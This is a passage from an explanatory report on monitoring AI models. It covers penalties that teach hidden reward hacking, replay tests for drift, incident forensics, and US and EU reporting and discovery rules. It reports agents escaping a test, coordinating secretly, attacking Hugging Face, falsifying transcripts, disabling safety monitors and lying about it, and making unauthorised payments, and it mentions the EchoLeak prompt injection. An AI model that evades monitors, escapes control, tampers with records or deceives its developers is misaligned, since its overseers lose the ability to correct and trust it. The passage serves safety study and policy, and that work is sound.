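Hochberg uses a simple mathematical model to work out when a penalty backfires. A completed task earns a reward of 1, cheating subtracts a small amount, and hiding the cheating subtracts a little more. A monitor cancels the reward when it catches the cheating. "Hidden" cheating means any form that the monitor catches less often, whatever the reason.

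Suppose the monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 40% of hidden cheating, and that cheating and hiding it each cost 0.05. On a task that nobody can solve honestly, the average payoffs are

open cheating = 1 − 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.05
hidden cheating = 1 − 0.40 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.50
giving up = 0

Training therefore favours hidden cheating. The monitor would have to catch more than 90% of it to make it earn less reward than giving up. The penalty works much better on tasks the model can solve. If honest work carries a deduction of 0.30, it earns a net reward of 0.70, which is more than either kind of cheating earns. Hochberg found that penalties tend to produce hidden cheating on tasks where the model isn't confident of succeeding honestly.

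Nobody has measured these costs and detection rates in a real language model, but there is some related evidence. Hochberg reanalysed 266 training runs from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a study that penalised coding models for triggering a deception detector. In 119 runs, the detector gave the finished model a low score. But in 75 of those, the share of programs that passed a visible test was more than 10 percentage points higher than the share that passed all the tests, including hidden ones. A low score was therefore weak evidence that the model was doing the work properly.

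The same data also show a benefit from penalties. Gaps of more than 30 points appeared in 21 of 29 runs without a penalty but in only 13 of 90 with the largest penalty. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) likewise found that models can learn to evade even accurate monitors during training, but that better-designed monitoring can reduce the misbehaviour.

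A company can also create this pressure by accident. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that it had broken its own policy by scoring the chain of thought (CoT), or written reasoning, of some models during training, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear loss in its ability to monitor the models but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had seen an early draft, and reported in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that OpenAI changed the post to address Redwood's most important criticisms.

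Anthropic has had similar accidents. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's reasoning to the program that assigned rewards. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time.

Hochberg reports that OpenAI now leaves rewards unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag something in training, because penalising the behaviour risks teaching models to hide it. It is safer to find out why the bad behaviour earned a reward and fix the cause. If a coding model cheats because it can pass a test without solving the task, the developer can repair the test. The developer can also reward a model for reporting that a task is impossible, but must then check some of the reports, because the model could earn the reward by giving up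 on tasks it could have solved.

Another precaution is to keep a second monitor out of training and compare how often the two monitors flag answers. Suppose 5% of a model's answers contain misbehaviour, which the training monitor catches 40% of the time and the second monitor catches 80% of the time. Ignoring false alarms, the training monitor flags 2% of all answers and the second monitor flags 4%. If training had removed the misbehaviour, both figures would be close to zero. The comparison fails if both monitors miss the same misbehaviour, and it can mislead if nobody knows their false-positive rates.

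A company could run the second monitor on stored outputs from before and after a round of training. It would need to include delivered answers as well as blocked ones, because misbehaviour that the first filter no longer detects would have reached users.

### Finding out why the block rate changed

*Drift* is a change over time in how a deployed system behaves. Suppose a company releases a new version of its model, and over the next month the share of answers that its filter blocks rises from 0.07% to 0.14%. The new version may be worse, users may have started asking riskier questions, or somebody may have made the filter stricter.

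The company tests the model with a method called *replay*. It takes a random sample of 50,000 prompts from before the release, runs them through the old and new versions, and checks both sets of answers with one frozen copy of the filter. The prompts and the filter are the same in both runs, so neither can explain a difference in the results.

At a rate of 0.07%, the filter should block about 35 of the old version's answers. If it blocks 35 from the old version and 36 from the new one, the cause is probably somewhere else. If it blocks 35 and 70, the model is the likely cause. Treating the counts as independent, the standard error of the difference is

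√(35 + 70) ≈ 10.2

and the difference of 35 is about 3.4 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference that large only about once in 1,500 comparisons.

The counts aren't independent, because both versions answered the same prompts. Suppose the filter blocked both versions' outputs on 20 prompts, only the old version's on 15, and only the new version's on 50. The 20 shared prompts don't distinguish the versions, so the comparison is between 15 and 50. The difference is still 35, but the standard error falls to √65, or about 8.1, which makes the difference 4.3 standard errors. A company therefore learns more if it keeps the result for each prompt instead of only the totals.

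A result of 35 and 36 makes a doubling very unlikely, but the new version's rate on these prompts could still be about a third lower or 60% higher than the old one's. The new version might also be worse only on requests that users began making after the release. The company can check this by running recent prompts through both versions.

It can test the other two explanations in a similar way:

| Possible cause | What the company runs | Result that points to this cause |
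|---|---|---|
| Model | 50,000 old prompts through both model versions, with one filter | 35 blocks for the old version, 70 for the new one |
| Filter | 50,000 stored answers through both filter versions | 35 blocks by the old filter, 70 by the new one |
| Prompts | 50,000 old prompts and 50,000 recent ones through one model version, with one filter | 35 blocks on the old prompts, 70 on the recent ones |

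The filter test requires the original answers, including the suppressed ones. If the company had kept only the answers it delivered, the old filter would have nothing to block, so nobody could see which of its blocks the new filter would drop.

There may be more than one cause. If the model and the prompts each raised the rate by 40%, the rate would roughly double. But replaying 50,000 prompts through each model would give about 35 blocks for one and 49 for the other, a difference of only 1.5 standard errors. The company would need to replay about 200,000 prompts to get a difference of 3 standard errors.

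A model's answers also vary without any update. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the same version gave a different answer 2.8% or 7.0% of the time when researchers asked again. The company should run the old version twice before comparing it with the new one, to see how much the results differ by chance.

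The block rate can stay the same while individual outcomes change. If the filter blocks 35 answers from each version, but on entirely different requests, the outcome has changed for 70 requests. *RADE* proposes measuring the share of requests whose outcome changes between versions, which here is 70 in 50,000, or 0.14%. This measure would still miss an answer that went from good to bad if the filter allowed both versions, so someone also has to check the answers.

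A doubling may also be less unusual than it looks. Williams and colleagues report that, in OpenAI's data on the GPT-5 series, misbehaviour rates typically varied more while one model was in service than they changed from one model to the next. Some of that variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions while they were in service.

Customers may not know when a provider's model has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that when ChatGPT-5 was tested twice under the same name, two months apart, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Providers can point such a name at a newer model, but even a name tied to one version isn't a complete safeguard. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that one measure of a Claude model's moral judgments halved between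 June and August, while a related measure was unchanged. Anthropic says it doesn't update the weights or configuration behind that model's name. The paper suggests that the software around the model can still change, and advises researchers to record dates and repeat a few reference tests.

A block rate can also fall because the filter is off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this lasted eleven months, during which those filters could not have blocked anything the model wrote in those chats. A company that counts blocks should therefore also record how many answers the filter checked.

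Replay requires the prompt, any earlier messages and any documents that came with them, so a company that has kept only scores and categories can't do it. Under zero data retention, the provider has none of this material. The company also has to keep the old model and the old filter in working order. But it doesn't have to store every conversation. In the example with 10 million outputs, a sample of 50,000 is 0.5% of the traffic, so the company could still delete most users' conversations on the ordinary schedule.

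### Replaying conversations before a release

A company can also use replay to spot likely problems in a new model before anyone uses it. Williams and colleagues tested their forecasting method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5 models from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing identifying details.

Across 60 comparisons, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the rates in live use, on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, and a forecast can achieve a high correlation just by ranking the common ones above the rare ones. The team registered its predictions for GPT-5.4 in advance, but improved the simulation after the model's release and revised the predictions. The revised forecasts were still blind, because nobody on the team had yet looked at the live results.

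The method has two advantages over a collection of past failures. First, an automated search of the simulated replies would have found the calculator trick before GPT-5.1's release, even though nobody had thought to test for it. Second, models rarely treat the simulated conversations as tests. On three measures of whether a model recognises a test, the rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations.

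Outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use public ones. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. The estimated rates of misbehaviour for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were wrong by a factor of roughly three on average. These estimates are too rough to detect a doubling in the rate of a problem, but an auditor can use them to tell which problems are common and which are rare.

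Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts. Results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, were available for 11 of the models, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. The graders were OpenAI models, which may have favoured their own company's answers. The agreement may also mean that both methods mostly measure ordinary failures, such as made-up facts, and reveal little about rare, dangerous ones.

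With WildChat, errors were about 37 times as large for the kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected to agents, such as lying about what a tool returned, as for the other kinds. Most WildChat conversations are short exchanges of text, whereas an agent may make hundreds of tool calls, each depending on the results of earlier ones.

This makes replay hard even for a company with its own records. Suppose the pharmacy wants to replay the day its assistant tried to order 900 tablets. Stock levels have changed since then, and the supplier may have a new website. If the new model checks the stock before ordering and the old one didn't, the record has no result to return for that check. The pharmacy can't let the new model use the real ordering system either, because the model might order 900 tablets.

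Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the tools and tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. The simulator could look up what the tools had returned in the original task and in other tasks. It could also run commands on a copy of the code as it was at the time, and it had read-only access to network services.

To test how realistic the simulations were, the team showed a judge one real and one simulated continuation of a task and asked which was real. The simulated version fooled the judge 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The simulator and the judge both used GPT-5.4, so a stronger judge might still tell the difference.

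The improvement came from having much more data than a transcript contains. A company that wants to replay its agents' work has to store the files they worked on and the results of their tool calls, including failed calls, because unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave. For the pharmacy, those results would include other customers' prescriptions.

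## Reconstructing an incident from stored outputs

Replay shows how a model tends to behave across many conversations. An incident investigator has to establish what the model produced in a single event, how much of it took effect, what caused it, and whether anyone had missed a warning. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both carried out large incident investigations after their models broke into other organisations' computers. Both companies worked from stored records, but neither reports using any output that a safety filter had blocked. There were no blocked outputs to use, because both companies had switched those filters off during the tests to measure how well the models could hack.

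The two investigations are still good evidence of what investigators need and which records they tend to lack.

### The 2026 reviews

OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company searched 141,006 test runs and had found three incidents by the next day. In each, Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access and instructed it to break into a fictional company's systems. A misconfiguration had left Claude connected to the internet, and it broke into real systems. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed the break-in.

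The search missed some relevant runs. In its September follow-up, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic explains that it had relied on an AI agent for the search because it wanted to disclose quickly. In August, while gathering files for METR, it found another set of runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million *transcripts*, the full records of what a model wrote, did and received. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, finding the same four incidents and no others as serious. That result depends on one Claude model's judgement of others, but METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently.

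OpenAI's incident, which involved many more agents, happened while the company was testing an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, some of which turned out to be impossible. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to leave each other messages on a shared software server, got onto the internet, and attacked Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. They concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and 700 had joined the attack.

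### Fixing the time and the versions

In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) advise investigators to collect the shortest-lived evidence first. The exact text given to a model may exist only while it is answering, whereas logs usually last longer and the model's own files longer still. Investigators also need to know the model's version so that they later test the right model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list proving which version was running as an unsolved problem.

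Even OpenAI's own transcripts had only approximate start and end times, with no times for individual actions. METR needed those times to work out who had influenced whom, because a message could only have led an agent to join the attack if it was posted before the agent joined. METR reconstructed approximate times and checked its method against exact times that OpenAI recovered for 20 actions.

A suppressed output can help to date a fault. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant gives a customer bad advice about warfarin in April, shortly after an update. If the filter blocked the same advice from the previous version in March, the fault is older than the update. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies also keep a log of changes to the model and the software around it, so that an investigator could see what else changed between the two dates.

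### Recovering the prompts and outputs

Ezell and colleagues want companies to keep the full activity log, including the inputs and outputs of the filters. They also want a record of what the agent did or attempted with its tools, and the state of each tool before, during and after. If the pharmacy followed this advice, its record of the blocked order for 900 tablets would include the order, the check's result and the contents of the basket.

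Under this proposal, an incident report would contain a redacted log, and investigators could ask for the complete one. After a severe incident, investigators might also need to run the same version of the model in the same conditions, on the company's premises if necessary.

Ezell and colleagues illustrate the need for stored records with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Copilot may have mistaken the instructions for the user's own, or it may have recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. The two explanations require different fixes, but the public advisories don't contain enough information to tell which is right. An investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning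 and its outputs.

Ezell and colleagues concede that a full investigation may not be possible under zero data retention. They suggest that strict eligibility rules could partly compensate by reducing certain kinds of incidents, such as misuse. This is reasonable for misuse, since a vetted hospital is unlikely to use the model to cause harm deliberately. Eligibility rules do much less to prevent accidents, because the model can make the same mistake about warfarin for a vetted hospital as for any other user.

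What an investigation can establish also depends on who conducts it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider can inspect the model and its training data. The firm has its logs, its prompts and the documents the assistant consulted. An outside regulator may have only the inputs and outputs, which support only weak conclusions about the cause. Such a regulator can't see a suppressed output unless somebody hands it over. The firm can see one only if the provider returned it, and many providers return just a category or a score.

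Records can also be incomplete without anyone noticing. Most of METR's transcripts were missing a little activity, partly because resetting an agent's workspace wiped its recent history. METR picked 100 messages at random from the board, searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one, and concluded that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A company could similarly check its store of suppressed outputs by picking 100 entries at random from the filter's log and counting how many of the corresponding drafts are in the store.

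METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, but OpenAI's cyber classifiers interfered at first. OpenAI had to provide access without the classifiers, and METR calls that access crucial. Anyone who uses a model to review blocked attack code will probably have the same problem.

### Comparing what the model generated with what took effect

Comparing the draft, the filter's verdict and the delivered text can show which part of the system failed. If the model wrote bad advice and the filter let it through, both failed. But if the model wrote "He can take ibuprofen only if his doctor agrees", and software that shortens answers for text messages cut this to "He can take ibuprofen", the shortening software failed. If the pharmacy had stored only the delivered text, it would blame the model and might spend weeks retraining it.

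An agent's transcript may be wrong. In the OpenAI incident, some agents believed that a grader would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. They developed a way to run a different command from the one recorded. METR found successful uses in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small tests that were easy to spot. It found no sign of larger tampering, but acknowledges that a sufficiently successful attempt might leave no trace. A company that wants to know which actions a filter stopped should therefore have the filter keep its own record where the agent can't change it.

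Another organisation's records can also confirm what happened. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes how it connected its agents to the attack on July 20. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them while responding to a break-in. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation. Neither company could have made the connection as quickly from its own logs alone.

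A suppressed output has no such second source because it never reached anyone outside the company that blocked it. If the company loses its record, investigators usually have no other copy to examine.

### Testing explanations

In July, Anthropic judged its three incidents closer to operational failures than to a problem with the model's behaviour. Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic largely accepted that this belief explained the attacks. By September, after further tests, Anthropic had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims from Claude's stated reasoning alone.

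The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software, and fifteen real systems installed it. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result its tools had returned, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of these results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment for only about 1% of its actions.

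Anthropic then edited the transcript at chosen points and had the model continue from there. Just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%. It still acted against outside systems in about 45% of runs, the same as before. The model stopped trying to upload the package by its original route only when Anthropic inserted an explicit statement that the target was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs.

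These results undermine the simple explanation that the model attacked because it thought nothing was real. The tests used edited transcripts and simulated tool results, and the model was continuing a run in which it had already misbehaved, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. But Anthropic could not have run the tests without the full transcript.

Repeated runs can also show that a model behaved better in an incident than it usually does. In another of the incidents, an internal research model realised that its target was real and stopped. When Anthropic reran that transcript, the model usually continued the attack. Its stopping the first time may have been partly luck, just as a single harmful draft may be a rare accident.

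OpenAI's outside reviewers couldn't question the main model in this way because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack. This was a sensible precaution, but it left METR without one of the tools it considers most useful. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data, as well as read complete transcripts.

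Both companies also used their stored transcripts to check whether their filters and monitors would have helped. Anthropic found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked the three main incidents. A different monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the reasoning led it to classify the target as simulated. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The companies ran these checks after studying the incidents, so the same tools may perform worse on new ones.

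Such a test shows where a filter would have intervened, but not what the model would have done next. The OpenAI case suggests why that matters. On July 9, an agent tried to reach the internet and OpenAI's network controls blocked the request. The agent then got out by exploiting flaws in the software server. The blocked request is the closest thing to a suppressed output in either review. Investigators who have both the blocked action and the actions after it can see whether the model gave up or looked for another route.

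### Looking for earlier near misses

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. It traces the problem to May 8, when an agent in a training run tried and failed to get onto the internet through the software server. On May 12, another agent left the first message asking others for help. Later that month, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting internet access it wasn't supposed to have. On June 27, a security tool detected suspicious scanning. The staff on call traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

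On July 5, after the server crashed, responders discovered that agents had taken control of it. They preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and later rebuilt the server, which also cleared the message board. But the leaders of the response didn't know how significant the board was. OpenAI restarted the tests on July 7, and the agents had a new board by the next day.

OpenAI had records of many of these events at the time, but it had nobody who could see that a failed request in May, a scan in June and a crash in July were connected. This is a fair objection to expecting a store of suppressed outputs to prevent accidents. Sidhu and colleagues argue that companies should also preserve the organisational context, such as who approved a change and how staff passed on a warning. In this case, that information explains more about why the tests continued than any model output could.

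Companies often discover incidents long after they happen. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counts 19 cases that OpenAI had disclosed by mid-October. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. In one, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet on June 26 and made an unauthorised payment, which OpenAI discovered in September. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident.

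If the companies had deleted these transcripts after 30 days, they could not have reconstructed most of the cases. This suggests that 30 days is too short for finding problems that no alarm detected. It doesn't by itself justify keeping customers' conversations for seven months, because these transcripts came mostly from the companies' own training and test runs, where privacy is much less of a concern.

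A missing warning can also mean that monitoring was not running. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two October cases in which agents weakened or removed monitoring during coding work. OpenAI said it had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring off.

### A block in March and an injury in April

Suppose the pharmacy keeps its records for 30 days. On March 1, its assistant writes "Yes, ibuprofen is fine with warfarin", and the filter blocks it. Nobody reads the draft, and the pharmacy's system deletes it on March 31. On April 12, another customer asks the same question, the model makes the same mistake, and this time the filter misses it. The customer's father takes ibuprofen and has a serious bleed. The family complains on April 15.

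The April 12 conversation still exists, so the investigator can see the advice the customer received, but the store of blocked drafts goes back only to March 16. The draft that would have shown an earlier near miss was deleted 15 days before anyone had a reason to look for it.

Ezell and colleagues recommend extending the retention period for an investigation. This protects the April conversation if the pharmacy acts before May 12, but not the March draft, because nobody knew on March 31 that there would be an investigation.

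Now suppose the pharmacy deleted the text but kept the scores and versions:

| Question | If the March 1 draft survives | If only the scores and versions survive |
|---|---|---|
| Had the assistant made this mistake before? | Yes, in the same words | It had failed the leaflet check, but the subject is unknown |
| Was the filter right to block it? | Yes, because the leaflet warns of bleeding | Probably, if the score was far below the threshold |
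| Did a later update cause the fault? | No, the March version already had it | Unknown without further tests |
| Could the pharmacy have known about the danger? | Yes, if somebody had read the draft | It could have known that checks were failing, but not that one involved a dangerous combination of drugs |

The scores would still show a jump in failed leaflet checks, say from 300 in February to 900 in March, which would have given the pharmacy a reason to investigate.

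The investigator can learn a little more by running the April question through the version used in March. If that version gives the bad advice in 8 of 200 attempts, the model already had the fault in March, at a rate of about 4%. But this can't show that the model wrote such a draft for a real customer that month, or that the pharmacy had a chance to notice it.

If the pharmacy kept only a hash of each draft, the investigator could hash the sentence from April and search for a match. A match would show that the assistant had written exactly the same sentence on March 1, but a single extra comma would prevent a match.

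### Does anyone have to report a blocked output?

In most cases, nobody has to report the incident. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents once the Act's rules apply to them. The definition of a serious incident covers actual harm and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The March draft involved neither, so it would not count. The April injury could count only if the pharmacy's assistant were a high-risk system.

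The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers companies that develop the underlying models. Its reporting deadlines start when the company learns of an event, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, and the reports go to regulators instead of the public.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines incidents more broadly. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three involve harm that has occurred: injury or death after somebody steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), harm from a catastrophic risk, and injury or death after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth can apply before anyone is hurt. It covers a model that uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test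 designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. An earlier version tied its definition to disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused a billion dollars in damage, but the amended Act uses California's definition. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), large developers will have 72 hours to report.

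| Rule | Deadline for reporting | Does a successfully blocked output count? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise | No |
| EU code of practice | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | No, unless the event also caused a breach or harm |
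| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Usually not, but possibly if the model was deceiving its developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | The same as in California |

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers describes it as similar to the other two state laws, so it probably leaves out ordinary blocked outputs too. The law adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If a company has kept its blocked outputs, auditors might find some that it did not have to report.

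The exception for deception would apply to very few suppressed outputs. When a filter blocks attack code that a user asked for, the model hasn't tried to deceive its developer. One of the October cases comes closer, because a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its monitor and then told the programmer it had not. If a safeguard had blocked the removal command and the agent had lied about trying, the developer would have to decide whether a failed attempt counts as using deception to subvert monitoring, and whether it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI had not determined whether its agents were evading oversight or following instructions too eagerly, so even the developer may not know the answer by the deadline.

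Other misbehaviour can fall outside the rules even when it isn't blocked. OpenAI's agents filled a disused wiki with posts, which The Next Web notes doesn't fit cleanly into any of the European code's categories. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI says that neither it nor the industry has a standard for reporting this kind of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI now publishes some cases voluntarily, starting with six in September, according to Forlini.

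A duty to report every block would not be much use to a regulator. In the earlier example, one filter produced 6,799 blocks, and nearly three-quarters were mistakes. Sidhu and colleagues also ask whether repeated failures should count as one incident or many. That question would come up constantly with blocked outputs, since one attacker can cause hundreds in an afternoon.

Blocked outputs become relevant after a reportable injury, because regulators then want to know the cause. Ezell and colleagues quote a 2025 draft of the EU code that asked companies to describe the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable". Under that wording, a pharmacy's model provider that had kept the model's March draft would have to explain why nobody acted on it, while a provider that had deleted it could truthfully leave it out.

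## Stored outputs as evidence in lawsuits and investigations

Suppose the family in the warfarin case sues the pharmacy in a US federal court. The pharmacy still has the April conversation, so the family can prove what advice they received. They would also like to use the blocked draft of March 1 to show that the pharmacy should have foreseen the danger, but the pharmacy's system deleted it on March 31. Whether the court penalizes the pharmacy for that deletion depends mostly on the dates involved.

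### The rules on keeping records and handing them over

*Discovery* is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant records. Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a request must also be proportional to the case. The judge weighs the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, and the value of the records against the cost of producing them. A judge would almost certainly allow a request to search one month of blocked answers for "warfarin", but would probably reject a request for every customer conversation, because most have nothing to do with blood thinners.

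The *duty to preserve* is the obligation to stop deleting relevant records once litigation is reasonably expected. For the pharmacy, it began on April 15 at the latest, when the family complained. The pharmacy had already deleted the March draft on its ordinary schedule, so it probably broke no rule. If another customer's lawyer had written to the pharmacy on March 20 about bad advice on blood thinners, deleting the draft eleven days later might have breached the duty.

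Rule 37(e) applies when a company loses electronic records that it should have kept. The judge can penalise the company only if it failed to take reasonable steps to keep the records and they can't be restored or replaced. If the loss hurt the other side, the judge can order measures no greater than necessary to repair the damage, such as letting that side tell the jury about the deletion. The harshest measures require a finding that the company meant to keep the evidence out of the case, and carelessness isn't enough. With that finding, the judge may presume that the lost records were unfavourable, tell the jury to do so, or decide the whole case against the company.

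A different part of the rule, 37(b), covers disobeying a court's discovery order, and the other side doesn't have to prove intent.

Neither provision requires a company to create records it never had, but a court can order it to start. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), film studios sued TorrentSpy, a search site for pirated files. Its server held users' requests briefly in memory without logging them. The court ordered TorrentSpy to begin saving that data but did not punish it for failing to save it earlier. A company that discards every blocked draft within a second could receive a similar order once somebody sues.

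### The order to stop deleting ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to train their models and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduces them. Other publishers and authors filed similar suits, and a federal court in Manhattan now handles the cases together. Judge Sidney Stein presides, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang manages discovery.

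In January 2025 the publishers asked Wang to make OpenAI keep all of ChatGPT's output logs, which are ordinary conversation logs. She refused, but asked OpenAI why it couldn't separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May she still had no satisfactory answer. Wang's *Order* (2025) of May 13 directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even when users or privacy laws (such as Europe's right to erasure) required the deletion.

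OpenAI asked Judge Wang to reconsider her preservation order, arguing that keeping everything was disproportionate to the needs of the case (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, *Order*, May 16, 2025). Wang left the order in place. OpenAI told its users that the order did not apply to ChatGPT Enterprise or to business customers with zero data retention.

The duty ended for most new conversations on September 26, 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved the following month. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, along with chats from certain accounts the publishers had identified. For more than four months, then, pressing "delete" did not remove a consumer's chat on the schedule in OpenAI's retention policy. A court order can override any published retention period in the same way, even if the policy doesn't say so.

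### Twenty million conversations

The publishers asked for a sample of 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered 20 million, which the publishers accepted as a first step. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million after *de-identifying* them, which means removing or masking details that point to a person.

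OpenAI (2025) objected in a December memorandum that de-identified text can still contain private matters. This is true, since a long account of somebody's illness is private even without their name. But Stein upheld Wang's order in January 2026. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, he found that she had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance, given the size of the sample, the de-identification and a court order limiting who could see the logs. He also thought users had a weaker privacy interest in conversations that they gave OpenAI voluntarily and that OpenAI kept in the normal course of business. A court would probably respond similarly if a company that routinely stores blocked drafts tried to withhold them all on privacy grounds.

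The way OpenAI removed private details caused more trouble. The publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) say the first version they received, in December, contained over 19 billion redactions. Wang put this at more than a thousand per conversation and called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on January 22, but the publishers complain that it still masked some of their own names and web domains. If so, a search for a newspaper's name would miss conversations where that name was masked. Anyone planning to keep suppressed outputs with private details masked should test whether the masked text still contains the information they need.

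The law firm Anderson Kill points out that the sample also excludes temporary chats, deleted chats and ChatGPT Enterprise logs. OpenAI told the publishers that it didn't have possession, custody or control of the Enterprise logs. As more businesses store conversations in their own cloud accounts, plaintiffs may have to subpoena dozens of customers separately for records that a single provider used to hold.

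### Project Giraffe and the older logs

Project Giraffe is OpenAI's long-running work to prevent ChatGPT from reproducing its training text. Moreno (2026), in *Judge Seeks Clarity On OpenAI's 'Project Giraffe' For IP Suit*, reports that the plaintiffs describe it as an effort to identify and block infringing outputs. If its filter stopped ChatGPT halfway through reproducing a newspaper article, that would be a suppressed output.

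The publishers wanted to question OpenAI under oath about the filter. In this kind of *deposition*, a company chooses a witness to speak for it, has to prepare that person, and is bound by the answers. OpenAI sent Vinnie Monaco, an employee who had written some of the project's code. Wang (2026), in *Opinion & Order Re: Monaco Deposition*, found that he was not sufficiently prepared. He couldn't estimate how many times OpenAI had evaluated the filter or determine whether it covered the publishers' articles. He had prepared for between two and five hours and spoken only to lawyers. The words "don't know" appear more than 40 times in his answers. OpenAI's lawyer objected more than 200 times, and Wang found that these objections had impeded the questioning. She noted that OpenAI had agreed to another three and a half hours of testimony, and she put off any decision on sanctions.

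Monaco also said he had reviewed "some metrics related to filter hits". OpenAI therefore has at least some figures on how often the filter detected protected text. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI kept the text itself.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two older collections, of 78 million and 10 million conversations. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that follows AI copyright cases, quotes her instructing the two sides to agree on how to de-identify the conversations. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that ChatGPT generated all 88 million before OpenAI introduced the filter.

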